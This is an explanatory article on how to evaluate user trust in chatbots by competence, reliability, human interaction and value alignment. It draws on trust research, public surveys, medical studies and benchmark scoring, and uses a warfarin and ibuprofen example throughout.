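# Evaluating user trust in chatbots by competence, reliability, human interaction and value alignment

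## What does it mean to trust a chatbot?

A chatbot is a computer system that people converse with in writing or by voice. Some chatbots follow rules written by programmers, but the best known, such as ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude, run on large language models. People ask them about medicines, legal disputes, elections and problems at home, and some act on the reply without asking anyone else. In an early 2026 poll of American adults by the health-research organisation KFF (2026), 32% said they had used AI for health information or advice in the past year. Roughly four in ten of those who asked about their physical health did not follow up with a doctor.

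Evaluators therefore want to know whether a chatbot deserves that kind of dependence, and whether its users depend on it to the right degree. One family of frameworks, which grew out of research on trustworthy machine learning, divides the question into competence, reliability, support for human interaction and value alignment. But evaluators need to define "trust" before they can test for it. In *A Need for Trust in Conversational Interface Research*, Edwards and Sanoubari (2019) found little agreement on what the word meant for systems that people talk to, and researchers still disagree.

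### Trust, belief and behaviour

The most widely used definition of trust comes from the study of workplaces. *An Integrative Model of Organizational Trust* (Mayer, Davis and Schoorman, 1995) defines it as the "willingness of a party to be vulnerable to the actions of another party". The person who trusts expects the other to do something that matters, and accepts being vulnerable whether or not they can monitor or control what the other does. Trust therefore requires something to be at stake, but it exists before any risk is taken. A supervisor who would let an employee handle an important account already trusts the employee, though the supervisor risks nothing until the employee takes over the account.

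Mayer and colleagues limited their definition to a party whom the truster sees as acting with volition. A farmer who plants a crop takes a risk on the rain, they point out, but does not trust the weather. A chatbot may not meet this condition either. *Trust in automation* (Lee and See, 2004), a review of research on autopilots and other automatic controls, avoids the problem by defining trust as the attitude that an "agent", which can be a person or a machine, will help someone reach a goal when the outcome is uncertain and the person stands to lose by it. Both definitions require stakes and distinguish trust from behaviour, which matters more to an evaluator than whether trust is an attitude or the willingness that follows from one. On this understanding, trust in a chatbot is a user's willingness to depend on it when they stand to lose something if it is wrong.

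A man who takes warfarin, a blood thinner, hurts his back and asks a chatbot whether he can take ibuprofen. He shouldn't take it without asking a doctor, because the two drugs together raise the risk of serious bleeding. His trust in the chatbot is his willingness to decide based on its reply alone.

Trustworthiness, by contrast, consists of the properties of the chatbot that justify depending on it, whatever the man thinks. For instance, it might get drug interactions right, including this one, however he phrased the question. Perceived trustworthiness is what he believes about those properties. He cannot inspect them, so he relies on cues. *Campus AI vs. Commercial AI* (2025), a comparison of a university's own chatbot with ChatGPT, describes a model in which some cues reflect the system's real qualities, while others, such as the design of the interface, have little to do with them but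 can still influence the user strongly. Reliance is what he does, which here means taking the tablet or leaving it in the box.

Ideally, all four agree: the chatbot is good, the user believes it is good, he is willing to follow its advice, and he doesn't take the ibuprofen. But suppose the chatbot correctly warns him, and he takes the ibuprofen anyway because he has read too many stories about chatbots inventing answers. The chatbot is trustworthy, but he doesn't benefit because he doesn't trust it. Lee and See describe a similar case in industry, where paper-mill operators rejected automatic controllers and so lost much of the controllers' benefit.

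Or suppose the chatbot gives poor advice and the man believes it. The reply is fluent and calm, explains what ibuprofen does, and tells him to go ahead. Lee and See illustrate misplaced belief with the cruise ship *Royal Majesty*, which ran aground after its crew relied on a faulty navigation system for 24 hours.

It is hard to say how often a chatbot would fail him on a question like his. In *Evaluating a large language model (ChatGPT-5) for detecting potential drug–drug interactions*, Ceylan, Ekin and colleagues (2026) gave ChatGPT-5 the medication lists of 101 intensive-care patients, asked for serious interactions only, and compared the results with a standard interaction checker. ChatGPT-5 produced 726 alerts. Nearly half of them, 349, concerned drugs between which the checker listed no interaction, and ChatGPT-5 did not mention 25 interactions that the checker rated as major. On this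 evidence, a user would have been wrong either to believe all of its answers or to dismiss them all. However, the lists averaged eight drugs, the checker is fallible, and the model dates from September 2025. A current model asked about a single well-known pair would probably do better.

People may also follow a chatbot's advice without trusting it. Mayer and colleagues note that a lack of alternatives can make people cooperate with someone they do not trust. For example, a man with back pain, no regular doctor and no open pharmacy might do what a chatbot says even though he doesn't expect it to be right. He is willing to act on the advice, but he would stop relying on the chatbot if he could reach a pharmacist. KFF found that among Americans who had used AI for health information, 19% cited the cost of seeing a provider as a major reason, and 18% cited the lack of a regular provider or an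 appointment. Among users under 30, those shares were 29% and 38%.

Records of use are weak evidence of trust, and trust is weak evidence of quality. Researchers sometimes conflate the three. *What Shapes User Trust in ChatGPT?* (2025), a study of university students, defines trust in ChatGPT as "calibrated reliance", which combines an attitude, a behaviour and a standard of correctness. Taken literally, this definition implies that a student who believes every false answer from ChatGPT does not trust it.

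To say that someone trusts a chatbot, we also have to say what they trust it to do. Mayer and colleagues make the same point about trust between people when they ask, "Trust them to do what?" Edwards and Sanoubari distinguish users who think a system is faulty from those who think it is out to deceive, and note that others worry mainly about what happens to their data. The man on warfarin could be confident in the chatbot's knowledge of pharmacology but uneasy about where his medical history ends up. In KFF's poll, 41% of those who used AI for health had uploaded personal medical information, and most of those who had were concerned about its privacy.

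### Why more trust is not the aim

A user's trust is calibrated when it is high where the chatbot is dependable and low where it is not. Lee and See plot the user's trust against the system's capability, and the two match on the diagonal. Overtrust, above the diagonal, leads people to misuse the system. Distrust, below it, leads them to neglect a system that would have helped. *Calibrated Trust in Dealing with LLM Hallucinations* (2025) applies this scheme to language models, where the typical result of overtrust is that a user accepts a hallucination, a plausible but false statement.

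A user's trust should match a chatbot's ability on each kind of question, as well as its average ability. Suppose a chatbot is right 95% of the time about what a drug does and 65% of the time about which drugs are unsafe to combine. A user who asks both kinds of question equally often and expects it to be right 80% of the time on either is calibrated on average, but trusts it too little on the first kind and too much on the second. The user wastes effort checking answers about what a drug does, and accepts advice on combinations that is wrong more than a third of the time. In Lee and See's terms, trust has poor resolution when it barely changes as capability changes, and low specificity when it attaches to the system as a whole rather than the function in use.

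If evaluators aimed to maximize trust, the easiest way to succeed would be to improve the chatbot's appearance. A better-looking interface could make the chatbot seem more trustworthy without improving its pharmacology, and the man on warfarin would then be worse off whenever it got something wrong. For some chatbots, a change that lowers users' trust is an improvement. Parashou, in a 2025 essay on trust in language models, goes further and calls universal trust impossible, since different people use the same system for different purposes; the sensible goal is confidence that fits the system's capabilities, its limits and the context.

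Even a user whose trust is perfectly calibrated must still decide how far to rely on a chatbot. In Mayer and colleagues' model, people act on their trust when it exceeds the risk they perceive. In the warfarin case, a needless warning would leave the man with a night of back pain, whereas a missed one could put him in hospital. He might reasonably accept the chatbot's "no" but check its "yes" with a pharmacist, even though his estimate of how often it is right is the same in both cases.

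### Why a conversation is hard to judge

A large language model is a statistical model of text that its developer has fitted to an enormous body of writing. *Trust and Trustworthiness in Generative Artificial Intelligence* (Carson, Luong and Seifert, 2025) explains that the model composes a reply by repeatedly predicting a likely next word, and does not retrieve the answer from any one of the texts it was fitted to. Each prediction involves a little randomness, so the same question can produce different replies.

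A calculator is easier to judge than a chatbot because it does one kind of thing, does it the same way every time, and has visible limits. The software that pharmacists use to check drug interactions is nearly as easy to judge. *Drug-drug interaction identification using large language models* (Blotske, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) describes this software as perfect on the interactions in its database. When the researchers repeatedly asked three language models the same drug questions, the answers often changed between runs, though all three models are small or old by now. A search engine is less dependable than a calculator or an interaction checker, but it names its sources, so a reader can choose a hospital's page over a stranger's blog.

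A chatbot accepts any question and answers most in the same confident prose. Many now search the web and attach links, which help users who open them. But the style of a reply doesn't show whether the chatbot handles that kind of question well or badly, and Parashou notes that these models tend to sound certain while being wrong. Users may not notice the problem. In a later poll, KFF found that most people who use AI or social media for health information are confident they can tell true from false, and that few take steps to check.

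A good test score is more or less enough reason to trust a calculator, but it can fall far short for a chatbot. *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (Bean, Payne et al., 2026) describes a study in which 1,298 people in the UK read medical scenarios and answered what might be wrong and what to do about it. Some had the help of one of three language models, and the rest used whatever they would normally use at home. When given the scenarios directly, the models named a relevant condition in 94.9% of cases. In conversation with participants, the same models mentioned one in only 66% to 73% of cases. Participants who used a model included one in their final answers less than 34.5% of the time, less often than those without a model.

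The loss had two causes. First, people left out information. In 16 of the 30 conversations that the researchers read closely, the opening message gave only part of what was relevant. Second, the models typically offered a couple of suggestions, of which about a third were correct, and people were not much good at picking the right one. The models date from 2024, and newer ones may well ask better questions. Still, testing the model on its own could not have revealed either problem, and the standard medical benchmarks that Bean and colleagues tried did not predict them.

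An average also doesn't show how much individual answers vary. Two participants in that study sent very similar descriptions of a bleed on the brain, but one was told to lie down in a dark room and the other to seek emergency care. Nor does accuracy show whose interests a chatbot serves, since it could be right about ibuprofen every time and still pass the man's prescriptions on to an advertiser. An accuracy score measures competence but not reliability, support for human interaction or value alignment.

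### How far the public trusts chatbots

*Large Language Models in the UK* (Enock and Margetts, 2026) reports a December 2025 survey of 2,002 British adults. Each respondent rated six sources of information, including chatbots, on two topics drawn at random from a list of six. The four-point scale ran from "not at all" to "very much".

| Topic | Trust chatbots at least somewhat | Trust them very much |
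|---|---|---|
| Public services | 70.8% | 23.5% |
| Climate change | 69.8% | 24.4% |
| Legal matters | 69.0% | 18.7% |
| Health issues | 66.9% | 18.0% |
| Elections | 63.0% | 15.6% |
| Personal relationships | 37.6% | 9.7% |

Most of this trust is only moderate, and on every topic fewer than a quarter of people chose the top rating. People trusted experts, online search, and friends and family more than chatbots, except on climate change, where they trusted chatbots more than their friends. They trusted newspapers, television and social media less than chatbots on every topic.

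Of the factors Enock and Margetts examined, regular use was the most strongly associated with trust. People who used chatbots at least weekly had 3.3 to 4.5 times the odds of trusting them at least somewhat, depending on the topic, whereas age and politics made small differences. A single survey cannot show whether using chatbots increases trust or trust leads people to use them.

The table's respondents came from an online panel of volunteers, and 93% had used a chatbot, against 58% in another UK survey from 2026. If chatbot users are more trusting and the panel has too many of them, the table's percentages are probably too high for the country as a whole. In KFF's American poll, which recruited most of its respondents by random sampling, 69% of people who had used AI for physical health advice trusted it for reliable health information, compared with 18% of everyone else. Together, that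 is about a third of all adults, or half the British figure for health. The countries and the questions also differ, so sampling doesn't explain the whole gap, but the table's ranking of topics and sources deserves more confidence than its percentages.

The answers also don't show what people will do. Respondents were judging information, so their ratings are closer to perceived trustworthiness than to a willingness to depend on a chatbot when something is at stake. Enock and Margetts observe that people may choose a source they trust enough and can reach at once over one they trust more. Respondents trusted experts more than chatbots on health, for example, but few experts are available to answer a question about ibuprofen late on a Sunday.

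## Where do the four dimensions come from?

The four dimensions come from management scholars' work on what makes a person trustworthy, which Kush Varshney, a machine-learning researcher at IBM, applied to AI. On the podcast ACM ByteCast (2023), he used a carpenter as an example. A homeowner wants a carpenter who can do the work, does it well in varied conditions, can talk things over so that each understands the other, and works for more than personal gain. Varshney said that these attributes "exactly map" to what we want from machine-learning systems, but the fit is looser than that, and an evaluator who uses the scheme has to decide how to handle the parts that don't fit.

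### From people to machines

Besides defining trust, Mayer, Davis and Schoorman proposed three factors that make a person seem trustworthy. Ability is skill at a particular kind of task. Benevolence is wanting to do good to the person who trusts, apart from any profit motive. Integrity is keeping to principles that the person who trusts finds acceptable. Mayer and colleagues thought that each factor could vary independently of the others, so that a skilled surgeon, for example, might care little about the patient.

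Lee and See adapted this account to automatic controls. They asked about a machine's performance (what it does and how well), its process (how it works, and whether its methods suit the situation) and its purpose (why its designers built it). A machine has no wishes, so the designers' intent takes the place of benevolence. Lee and See count reliability as part of performance and have no separate category for how well a machine communicates.

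Varshney developed his own scheme in steps. In an article for the student magazine XRDS (2019), he listed what a machine-learning system needs besides average accuracy. One item was a model whose workings people can follow, which he compared to a practice from the early food industry: Heinz sold its horseradish in clear glass when competitors used dark containers and bulked out their products with wood fibre. The list also included robustness to changing data and to tampering, fairness, documentation of the whole system, and use for social good, but he did not yet group the items. A year later, Varshney (2020), in *On Mismatched Detection and Safe, Trustworthy Machine Learning*, divided trust into basic accuracy, reliability, human interaction and aligned purpose.

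Varshney then set his machine-learning properties beside other people's lists. Mishra, Maister and colleagues, and Sucher and Gupta describe trustworthy people and organisations, while Toreini and colleagues, and Ashoori and Weisz, describe trustworthy AI. The table follows the version Varshney showed in a talk, *Interpretable Machine Learning for Safety and Teaming* (2022), with a few entries reworded. He numbered the columns in the talk, and the headings here are the names he used in 2020.

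| Source | Basic accuracy | Reliability | Human interaction | Aligned purpose |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mishra | competent | reliable | open | concerned |
| Maister and colleagues | credibility | reliability | intimacy | low self-orientation |
| Sucher and Gupta | competent | pursues its goals by fair means | accepts responsibility for all its effects | wants to serve others and not only itself |
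| Toreini and colleagues | ability | integrity | predictability | benevolence |
| Ashoori and Weisz | technical competence | reliability | understandability | personal attachment |
| Varshney, for machine learning | accuracy | fairness; distributional and adversarial robustness | explainability; value alignment; transparency; communication of uncertainty | social good; empowerment |

Distributional robustness means a system keeps working when its data change, and adversarial robustness means it keeps working when someone tries to break it. A system communicates uncertainty when it shows people how likely its output is to be correct.

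The entries under basic accuracy all mean roughly the same thing, but the entries under reliability and human interaction differ in meaning. Toreini and colleagues' "predictability" is listed under human interaction, though it is closer to what Mishra calls "reliable". Sucher and Gupta's entry about responsibility is listed beside openness, but a company can be open about the harm it does and still refuse to pay for it. Varshney's machine-learning row has no entry about responsibility.

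Ashoori and Weisz's "personal attachment" is out of place for another reason. Concern and benevolence are qualities of the carpenter, whereas attachment is a feeling the homeowner has. A lonely person could become attached to a chatbot whose owner built it to sell things. The table shows that people who write about trust often arrive at four attributes, but not that they arrive at the same four.

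### The case for each dimension

In an earlier set of slides, *Trustworthy AI*, Varshney (2021) used the runner Eliud Kipchoge to distinguish competence from reliability. Kipchoge showed competence in a single run in October 2019, when he covered the marathon distance in under two hours. He showed reliability by winning 13 of the 15 marathons that Varshney lists.

For machines, the distinction has a mathematical form. A developer collects examples that pair an input X with the correct answer Y, and looks for a function h that makes the average cost of errors small. The 2022 slides write this average as

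R(h) = E[L(h(X), Y)]

where L is the cost of giving the answer h(X) when the truth is Y, and E averages over all cases, weighting each by how often it occurs. A system with a low R is competent. But the developer can only estimate R from the examples collected, and the system may go on to meet cases of another kind.

Varshney's XRDS article describes three ways this can happen. The world may change, as it did for models trained on data from before COVID. Someone may tamper with the training examples. Or the examples may accurately record a world in which judges and employers treated some groups unfairly, so the system learns to repeat the unfairness. In each case the developer has fitted the system to one distribution of cases but needs it to work on another, which is why Varshney's 2020 paper could cover all three with one theory and group them under reliability.

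One remedy the same article mentions is to choose the function with the highest minimum accuracy across several distributions, instead of the highest average on one. Evaluators can use the same idea. If a chatbot answers 90% of questions correctly overall but only 70% of those in Spanish, the average describes its competence and the minimum shows a failure of reliability.

The comparison with carpenters is weak here. A homeowner who has seen a carpenter hang a hundred doors well can expect the next door to be fine, and can guess which jobs would be hard. The philosophical paper *Trustworthy AI*, which shares its title with Varshney's 2021 slides, argues that reliability counts for less in a machine than in a human expert, because machine-learning systems make "strange" errors that people don't expect from an expert. The argument concerns systems that sort things into classes. If it also holds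 for chatbots, good answers to hard questions are weak evidence that a chatbot will answer easy ones well, and evaluators have to test more kinds of cases than they would with a person.

Human interaction is one of the four dimensions because users combine what a machine tells them with what they already know. A theorem in Varshney's 2022 slides applies when a person and a machine have different evidence about a yes-or-no question. The machine sends its conclusion as a message with a fixed number of levels, and the person makes the final decision. A two-level message can only be "yes" or "no", but one with more levels can also convey how strongly the machine's evidence points either way, so the pair can reach a lower error rate.

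An answer of "probably not safe, but I'm unsure" lets the man on warfarin consider what he knows about his history of bleeding. But the theorem assumes that the person makes the best possible use of both sources, and that the two bodies of evidence are independent given the right answer. Real users don't make the best possible use of both sources, and neither did Bean and colleagues' participants when they chose among a model's suggestions.

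Varshney relies on the analogy to support aligned purpose and gives no comparable theorem for it. He argues that we trust people who are kind and selfless, so we will trust machine learning more when its makers use it to reduce poverty or illness.

### The move to chatbots

*Evaluating Chatbots to Promote Users' Trust* (Srivastava, Lakkaraju and colleagues, 2024; first released in 2023) applied the scheme to chatbots. It begins with a small test in which a student asked ChatGPT for the capitals of US states, changing the state and the name the user gave. ChatGPT always named the right capital, but the rest of the reply varied. For instance, when the user had a name common among African Americans, it offered to talk about civil rights. The student then built a simple chatbot from hand-written rules and a list of the 50 capitals, which gave the right answer every time, whatever the user's name.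 The test used the May 2023 version of ChatGPT, which is long out of date, but it still shows that two chatbots can have the same accuracy and differ in reliability.

Srivastava and colleagues conclude that correctness gives only a partial view of what users expect. For the rest, they turn to Varshney's self-published 2022 book, *Trustworthy Machine Learning*. They write that a trustworthy system has sufficient competence (or basic performance), reliability, support for human interaction, and alignment with human purpose (or values). They add that to trust a chatbot, people must be able to understand its output and its long-term impact, which is an argument for including human interaction. They don't argue that four is the right number of dimensions. They also sort existing tests by whether the tests treat a chatbot as software, as AI or as a tool for working with people.

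When they turn to a business's customers, they describe what a chatbot must do under three of the headings:

- **Performance:** it gives accurate, current information about the products or services that the customer is interested in.
- **Reliability:** it works robustly and safely under a range of conditions, without putting users' data at risk.
- **Human interaction:** it is open about the company's policies, personable, easy to talk to and quick to respond.

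Srivastava and colleagues give no entry for values. In their list of the parties with a stake in a business chatbot, they assign the public interest to regulators. This leaves a gap, because a bank's chatbot could meet all three requirements and still steer customers towards the account that earns the bank most. Srivastava and colleagues cite research by Mozafari and colleagues in which a business's interest conflicts with its customers'. Telling customers that they had dealt with a chatbot reduced their trust when the service was critical and the chatbot had solved their problem, so a company that only wanted more trust would have a reason not to tell them.

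### Fairness and values

Varshney places fairness under reliability, which makes sense for the mathematics. Yet his XRDS article also describes unfairness as one of the behaviours "not aligned with the values of society", which would put it under value alignment. Evaluators can use both placements if they separate two tasks: measuring whether a chatbot serves different groups equally well, which is a reliability test, and deciding which differences between groups matter, which requires a judgement about values. In the state-capitals test, comparing replies is enough to show that ChatGPT treated users differently according to their names, but explaining why an unrequested offer to discuss civil rights is worse than a punctuation error requires a view about stereotypes.

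The phrase "value alignment" is more confusing because it has two meanings. Varshney lists it under human interaction, next to explainability. On ACM ByteCast he said that explanations carry information from the machine to people, while value alignment lets people tell the machine what they want. His example was a program that played the video game Pac-Man. It learned one policy from games in which people showed it how to play without eating the ghosts, and a second for scoring as many points as possible. Another component chose between the two according to the situation.

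Varshney's last heading covers the ends that a system serves, which are social good and helping people of every social position pursue their own goals. He called this "aligned purpose" in 2020. The publisher called it "selflessness" when describing *Trust in Machine Learning* (Varshney, 2021), an early draft of his book. The finished book appears to keep the arrangement of the slides, since the adjectives on its cover follow the order of the columns: accurate; fair and robust; explainable and transparent; inclusive, empowering and beneficial. Srivastava and colleagues gloss "purpose" as "values", which gives the last dimension the name that Varshney had used for part of human interaction.

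Their wording is more useful for chatbots. Suppose the man on warfarin tells the chatbot to keep its answers short and leave out the warnings. Human interaction covers whether the chatbot understands the instruction. Whether it should then leave out the risk of bleeding is a question of value alignment, since following his instructions perfectly could serve him badly.

### What a longer list adds

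The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) divides trustworthiness into seven characteristics in *AI Risks and Trustworthiness* (2023), part of its AI Risk Management Framework. NIST is now revising the framework. The table matches each characteristic with the dimensions closest to it.

| NIST characteristic | Closest dimensions | What the four dimensions leave out |
|---|---|---|
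| Valid and reliable | Competence, reliability | Little |
| Safe | Competence, reliability, value alignment | People's ability to intervene or shut the system down |
| Secure and resilient | Reliability | Theft of the model or its data |
| Accountable and transparent | Human interaction | Who answers for harm |
| Explainable and interpretable | Human interaction | Little |
| Privacy-enhanced | Reliability, value alignment | Users' control over their personal data |
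| Fair, with harmful bias managed | Reliability, value alignment | Little |

Varshney's table has no entry for privacy. Srivastava and colleagues mention users' data under reliability, which makes sense for leaks, since a chatbot that leaks a medical history has malfunctioned. But if a company sells the history to an advertiser, the chatbot may have worked exactly as the company intended, and the complaint is about whose interests it serves. An evaluator who considers privacy only under reliability would miss this second kind of problem.

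Accountability is harder to fit in, because it belongs to an organisation more than to a chatbot. If the man takes the ibuprofen on the chatbot's advice and ends up in hospital, test questions can't show whether the company would investigate, correct the fault or compensate him. An evaluator would have to read its contracts and complaints procedures. NIST notes that accountability presupposes transparency, but a company may publish every test result and still accept no liability.

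NIST also describes conflicts between characteristics. Techniques that protect privacy can reduce accuracy when data are sparse, and an organisation may have to choose between accuracy and a system that people can interpret. NIST says that measurements can reveal such a trade-off but not how to resolve it, because the right choice depends on the values at stake in the setting. Scores on the four dimensions can likewise reveal a trade-off without showing which choice is right.

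NIST's seven headings are harder to remember than four, and several overlap. For example, NIST relates resilience to robustness, which it treats under validity and reliability. NIST also has no separate heading for whether a chatbot flatters its users or works against their interests, which value alignment covers directly.

### Trust that rests on feeling

Researchers also divide trust by its grounds. Cognitive trust rests on reasons for thinking that someone is capable and dependable. Affective trust rests on feeling, such as a sense that the other person cares. This division concerns the user, whereas the four dimensions concern the chatbot, so an evaluator can use both. (Whether users' own judgements fall into four groups is a separate question, which only data from users can answer.)

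The division shows a risk of friendliness that the four dimensions can hide. Srivastava and colleagues want a business chatbot to be personable, and a friendly manner helps people use it. But friendliness can also produce affective trust, which may persist when the advice is bad. An evaluator who records friendliness only as good interaction would credit the chatbot for it without checking whether it leads people to trust the chatbot too much.

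How much this matters probably depends on what the chatbot is for. Srivastava and colleagues cite interviews by Seitz, Bekmeier-Feuerhahn and Gohil (2022), who concluded that trust in diagnostic chatbots arises mostly on cognitive grounds. Trust may well arise differently in people who talk to a chatbot for company.

### Are there really four?

The four dimensions are not exhaustive, since they omit accountability, and their names aren't standard. *Mapping Trustworthiness in Large Language Models* (2025), a literature survey, records one definition of trust based on quality, reliability, accuracy and security, and another based on benevolence, competence and integrity. *Determinants of LLM-assisted Decision-Making* (2024) describes a seven-category scheme by Liu and colleagues, in which "reliability" means output that is correct, truthful and consistent, "with proper confidence". That definition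 covers competence, reliability and part of human interaction. Two evaluators who both report a reliability score may therefore have measured different things.

The dimensions are also not fully independent. On ACM ByteCast, Varshney described reliability as competence that "sticks around" in various conditions, so a system can't be reliable without being competent. Srivastava and colleagues, who model a conversation mathematically, instead call a chatbot reliable if the same prompt leads to the same or a similar reply, and they treat correctness separately. A chatbot that wrongly tells everyone on warfarin that ibuprofen is safe would be reliable by their definition but not by Varshney's. Varshney's definition is better for judging whether a chatbot deserves trust, but measuring consistency is still useful because evaluators can do it without knowing the right answers.

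The best numerical evidence on independence comes from machine-learning systems in general. *A Holistic Assessment of the Reliability of Machine Learning Systems* (2023) proposes five measures:

- accuracy on data like those the system learned from
- accuracy on data from a different distribution
- accuracy under attack
- calibration, meaning how well the system's stated confidence matches how often it is right
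- the ability to recognise unfamiliar inputs

The researchers applied these five measures to more than 500 models on three real-world datasets. According to a summary from the Montreal AI Ethics Institute, the measures were largely independent, though some techniques improved all five at once.

The study calls all five measures reliability. In Varshney's scheme, the first, accuracy on familiar data, would be competence. Calibration would fall at least partly under human interaction, because a system has to detect its limits before it can report them to people. The result supports testing competence separately from reliability, since accuracy on familiar data was a poor predictor of the other four measures. It also suggests that reliability is not a single quantity, because accuracy on changed data and accuracy under attack were largely independent of each other. If chatbots behave the same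 way, an evaluator who gives each dimension one score will miss differences within that dimension.

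## How is a chatbot's competence tested?

A chatbot's competence is how well it does its task under ordinary conditions. Evaluators usually test this by asking the chatbot questions and grading its replies. They need a defined task, a sample of questions like those users ask, a standard of correctness and a grading method. Each of these choices affects the score, so two careful evaluators can reach very different results for the same chatbot.

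### What an evaluator must supply

Suppose a pharmacy chain wants to know whether its chatbot can tell customers which medicines are safe to combine. "Answers questions about medicines" is too vague to test, so the chain has to decide whether the chatbot should also suggest alternatives and whether it should ask what else a customer takes before it answers. A chatbot that never asks could do well on a test of drug pairs and still give customers dangerous advice.

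Test questions should resemble the ones customers ask. Exam questions are convenient because someone has already written the answers, but they usually contain every relevant fact. Customers leave relevant facts out, as the participants did in Bean and colleagues' medical study. The man on warfarin might write "hurt my back, is ibuprofen ok?" without mentioning the warfarin.

A test also needs enough questions. A chatbot that gets 90% of customers' questions right will score between about 84% and 96% on 19 out of 20 random samples of 100 questions, so a three-point lead over a rival on a test that size is weak evidence that it is more accurate. With 3,000 questions, the range narrows to between about 89% and 91%.

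Evaluators judge correctness by comparing a chatbot's replies with a standard, which can also be wrong. Ceylan and colleagues' interaction checker, for instance, was fallible. Grading is easy when the answer is a date or a name, but someone has to read an answer that is a paragraph long. Evaluators increasingly give that job to another language model, and they then need to check a sample of its marks against a person's.

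### Testing a chatbot as software

A chatbot is also a piece of software, and Srivastava and colleagues describe four kinds of test that programmers already use. For the pharmacy chain they might look like this:

- **Unit tests** check one component, such as the part that matches a brand name to a drug.
- **Integration tests** check that components work together, for example that the drug's name reaches the interaction database intact.
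- **System tests** check the whole chatbot, including its connections to stock and customer records.
- **Acceptance tests** let the customer, here the chain itself, decide whether the finished product meets its requirements.

Unit tests suit a chatbot that runs on hand-written rules, because its programmers can inspect each part. In a chatbot that runs on a large language model, the model largely handles both interpreting the question and composing the reply, and nobody can test those steps separately. Srivastava and colleagues call such systems "truly blackbox". Unit tests can still check the software around the model, such as the database lookup, but evaluators have to judge the model by its replies.

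### A formal condition for correctness

In fields such as aircraft and chip design, engineers sometimes write down exactly what a system must do and check the system against that specification. Srivastava and colleagues sketch a similar specification for a chatbot that answers questions from a database. Let Q be a question in the database and A its answer. Let U be what the user writes, S what the chatbot replies, and d the distance between two pieces of text. The chatbot is correct if, for every pair of Q and A,

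d(U, Q) ≤ δ implies d(S, A) ≤ δ

The chatbot must answer any message within distance δ of a known question with a reply within δ of the known answer. If it meets this condition when δ is zero, it is "strictly correct", meaning that it answers a question worded exactly as in the database with the exact answer and nothing more. ChatGPT would fail the strict condition in the state-capitals test because it added other remarks to its correct answers.

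The condition works for state capitals. It is much less useful for a chatbot that people can ask about anything.

Both the distance measure and the threshold δ are hard to choose. "Ibuprofen is safe with warfarin" and "ibuprofen is unsafe with warfarin" differ by two letters, while "no, the two together can cause bleeding" shares few words with the second sentence but gives the same advice. Evaluators could measure distance in meaning instead of wording, but they would still have to choose δ. Good paraphrases fail if δ is too small, and wrong answers pass if it is too large. The condition can also become impossible to meet when δ is too large. If a user's message lies within δ of two known questions whose answers are more than 2δ apart, no reply can be within δ of both answers, as the condition requires.

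The condition also doesn't apply when a message is far from every question in the database, so a chatbot could invent a reply and still count as correct. For a general-purpose chatbot, that would exempt most of what people ask. And many requests have no single right answer to store. A good letter to a landlord can be written in many ways, and the right reply to "is that safe for me?" depends on what the user said earlier in the conversation.

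Later in the paper, Srivastava and colleagues replace the single answer with a set of correct replies to each prompt, and measure performance by how often the chatbot's replies are in that set. This allows for different good letters, but someone still has to decide which replies belong in the set.

Evaluators commonly test a chatbot's competence with a rubric, a list of things that a good reply must contain or avoid. HealthBench, for example, has 5,000 health conversations and rubrics written by physicians, according to the *AA-Omniscience v1.1* page from Artificial Analysis, a firm that compares AI models. A rubric can miss errors that its writers did not foresee, so graders in a test of legal work described on the same page also check each document against its sources. A document that contains a material false statement gets no credit, even if it meets every criterion.

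### Why wrong answers and abstentions need separate counts

Accuracy, the share of questions answered correctly, counts "I don't know" and a wrong answer as the same failure. Yet a man on warfarin who asks about ibuprofen can call a pharmacist if the chatbot says it doesn't know, but may take the drug if the chatbot wrongly says it's fine. Accuracy also rewards guessing over abstaining, because a guess is sometimes right.

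AA-Omniscience, Artificial Analysis' test of factual knowledge, counts the two separately. To build it, the firm used a program that drew questions from authoritative sources in business, law, health, software engineering, the sciences and the humanities, then revised or discarded the ambiguous ones (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, *AA-Omniscience*, 2025). For instance, "Which case addressed remoteness of damage in contract law?" could have several answers, so the program changed it to ask for a Privy Council case from 2020. The models cannot search the web during the test. They are instructed to answer only if they are confident, and are told that abstaining is better than being wrong.

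A language model then grades each reply. One question asks for the heating value of a type of coke, to one decimal place, and the correct answer is 24.8. A reply of "25" is partly correct, "28.0" is incorrect, and "I'm not certain" counts as not attempted. If c, p, i and a are the numbers of correct, partly correct, incorrect and unattempted questions, the three main scores are

accuracy = c / (c + p + i + a)

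hallucination rate = i / (p + i + a)

net score = 100 × (c − i) / (c + p + i + a)

The hallucination rate measures how often a model gives a wrong answer, rather than, say, declining to answer, when it fails to answer a question correctly. In November 2026, it was 59% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra and 55% for GPT-6.2 Sol, according to Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026). These figures don't mean that more than half of the models' answers were false. A model that answered 99 out of 100 questions correctly and the last one wrongly would have a hallucination rate of 100%.

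The net score is accuracy minus the percentage of false answers, so an evaluator can find that percentage by subtracting the net score from accuracy. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 had an accuracy of 79% and a net score of 67, so it answered about 12 in every 100 questions falsely. The other rows below use the same calculation with scores from Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (October 2026), except that the calculation for Claude Opus 5.5 starts from its net score and hallucination rate.

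| Model | Correct, per 100 questions | False | Partly correct or no answer | Hallucination rate | Net score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 79 | 12 | 9 | about 57% | 67 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 65 | 17 | 17 | 50% | 48 |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 58 | 4 to 5 | 37 to 38 | 11% | 54 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 48 | 2 | 50 | 4% | 46 |

Fable 5.2 answers many more questions correctly than Google's Gemini 4 Carbon, but it also gives more than twice as many false answers, because Carbon usually declines to answer when it doesn't have the correct answer.

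Whether Fable 5.2 or Carbon is better depends on how much harm a false answer does. Suppose a correct answer earns 1 point, a false one loses k points, and any other response scores 0. Over 100 questions, Fable 5.2 scores 79 − 12k and Carbon about 58 − 4.5k, so they are equal when k is about 2.8. The published net score uses k = 1, which puts Fable 5.2 ahead. If a false answer does ten times as much harm as a correct one does good, which seems a modest estimate for drug interactions, Fable 5.2 scores −41 and Carbon 13. Readers can choose their own k if evaluators publish the separate counts.

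A low hallucination rate is not enough to show competence either. A model that declined every question would have a hallucination rate of zero and a net score of zero, and Jackson and colleagues point out that this score would have placed it fourth among the 36 models they tested in 2025. On the current list, LFM3-1.7B, a very small model, has the third-lowest hallucination rate.

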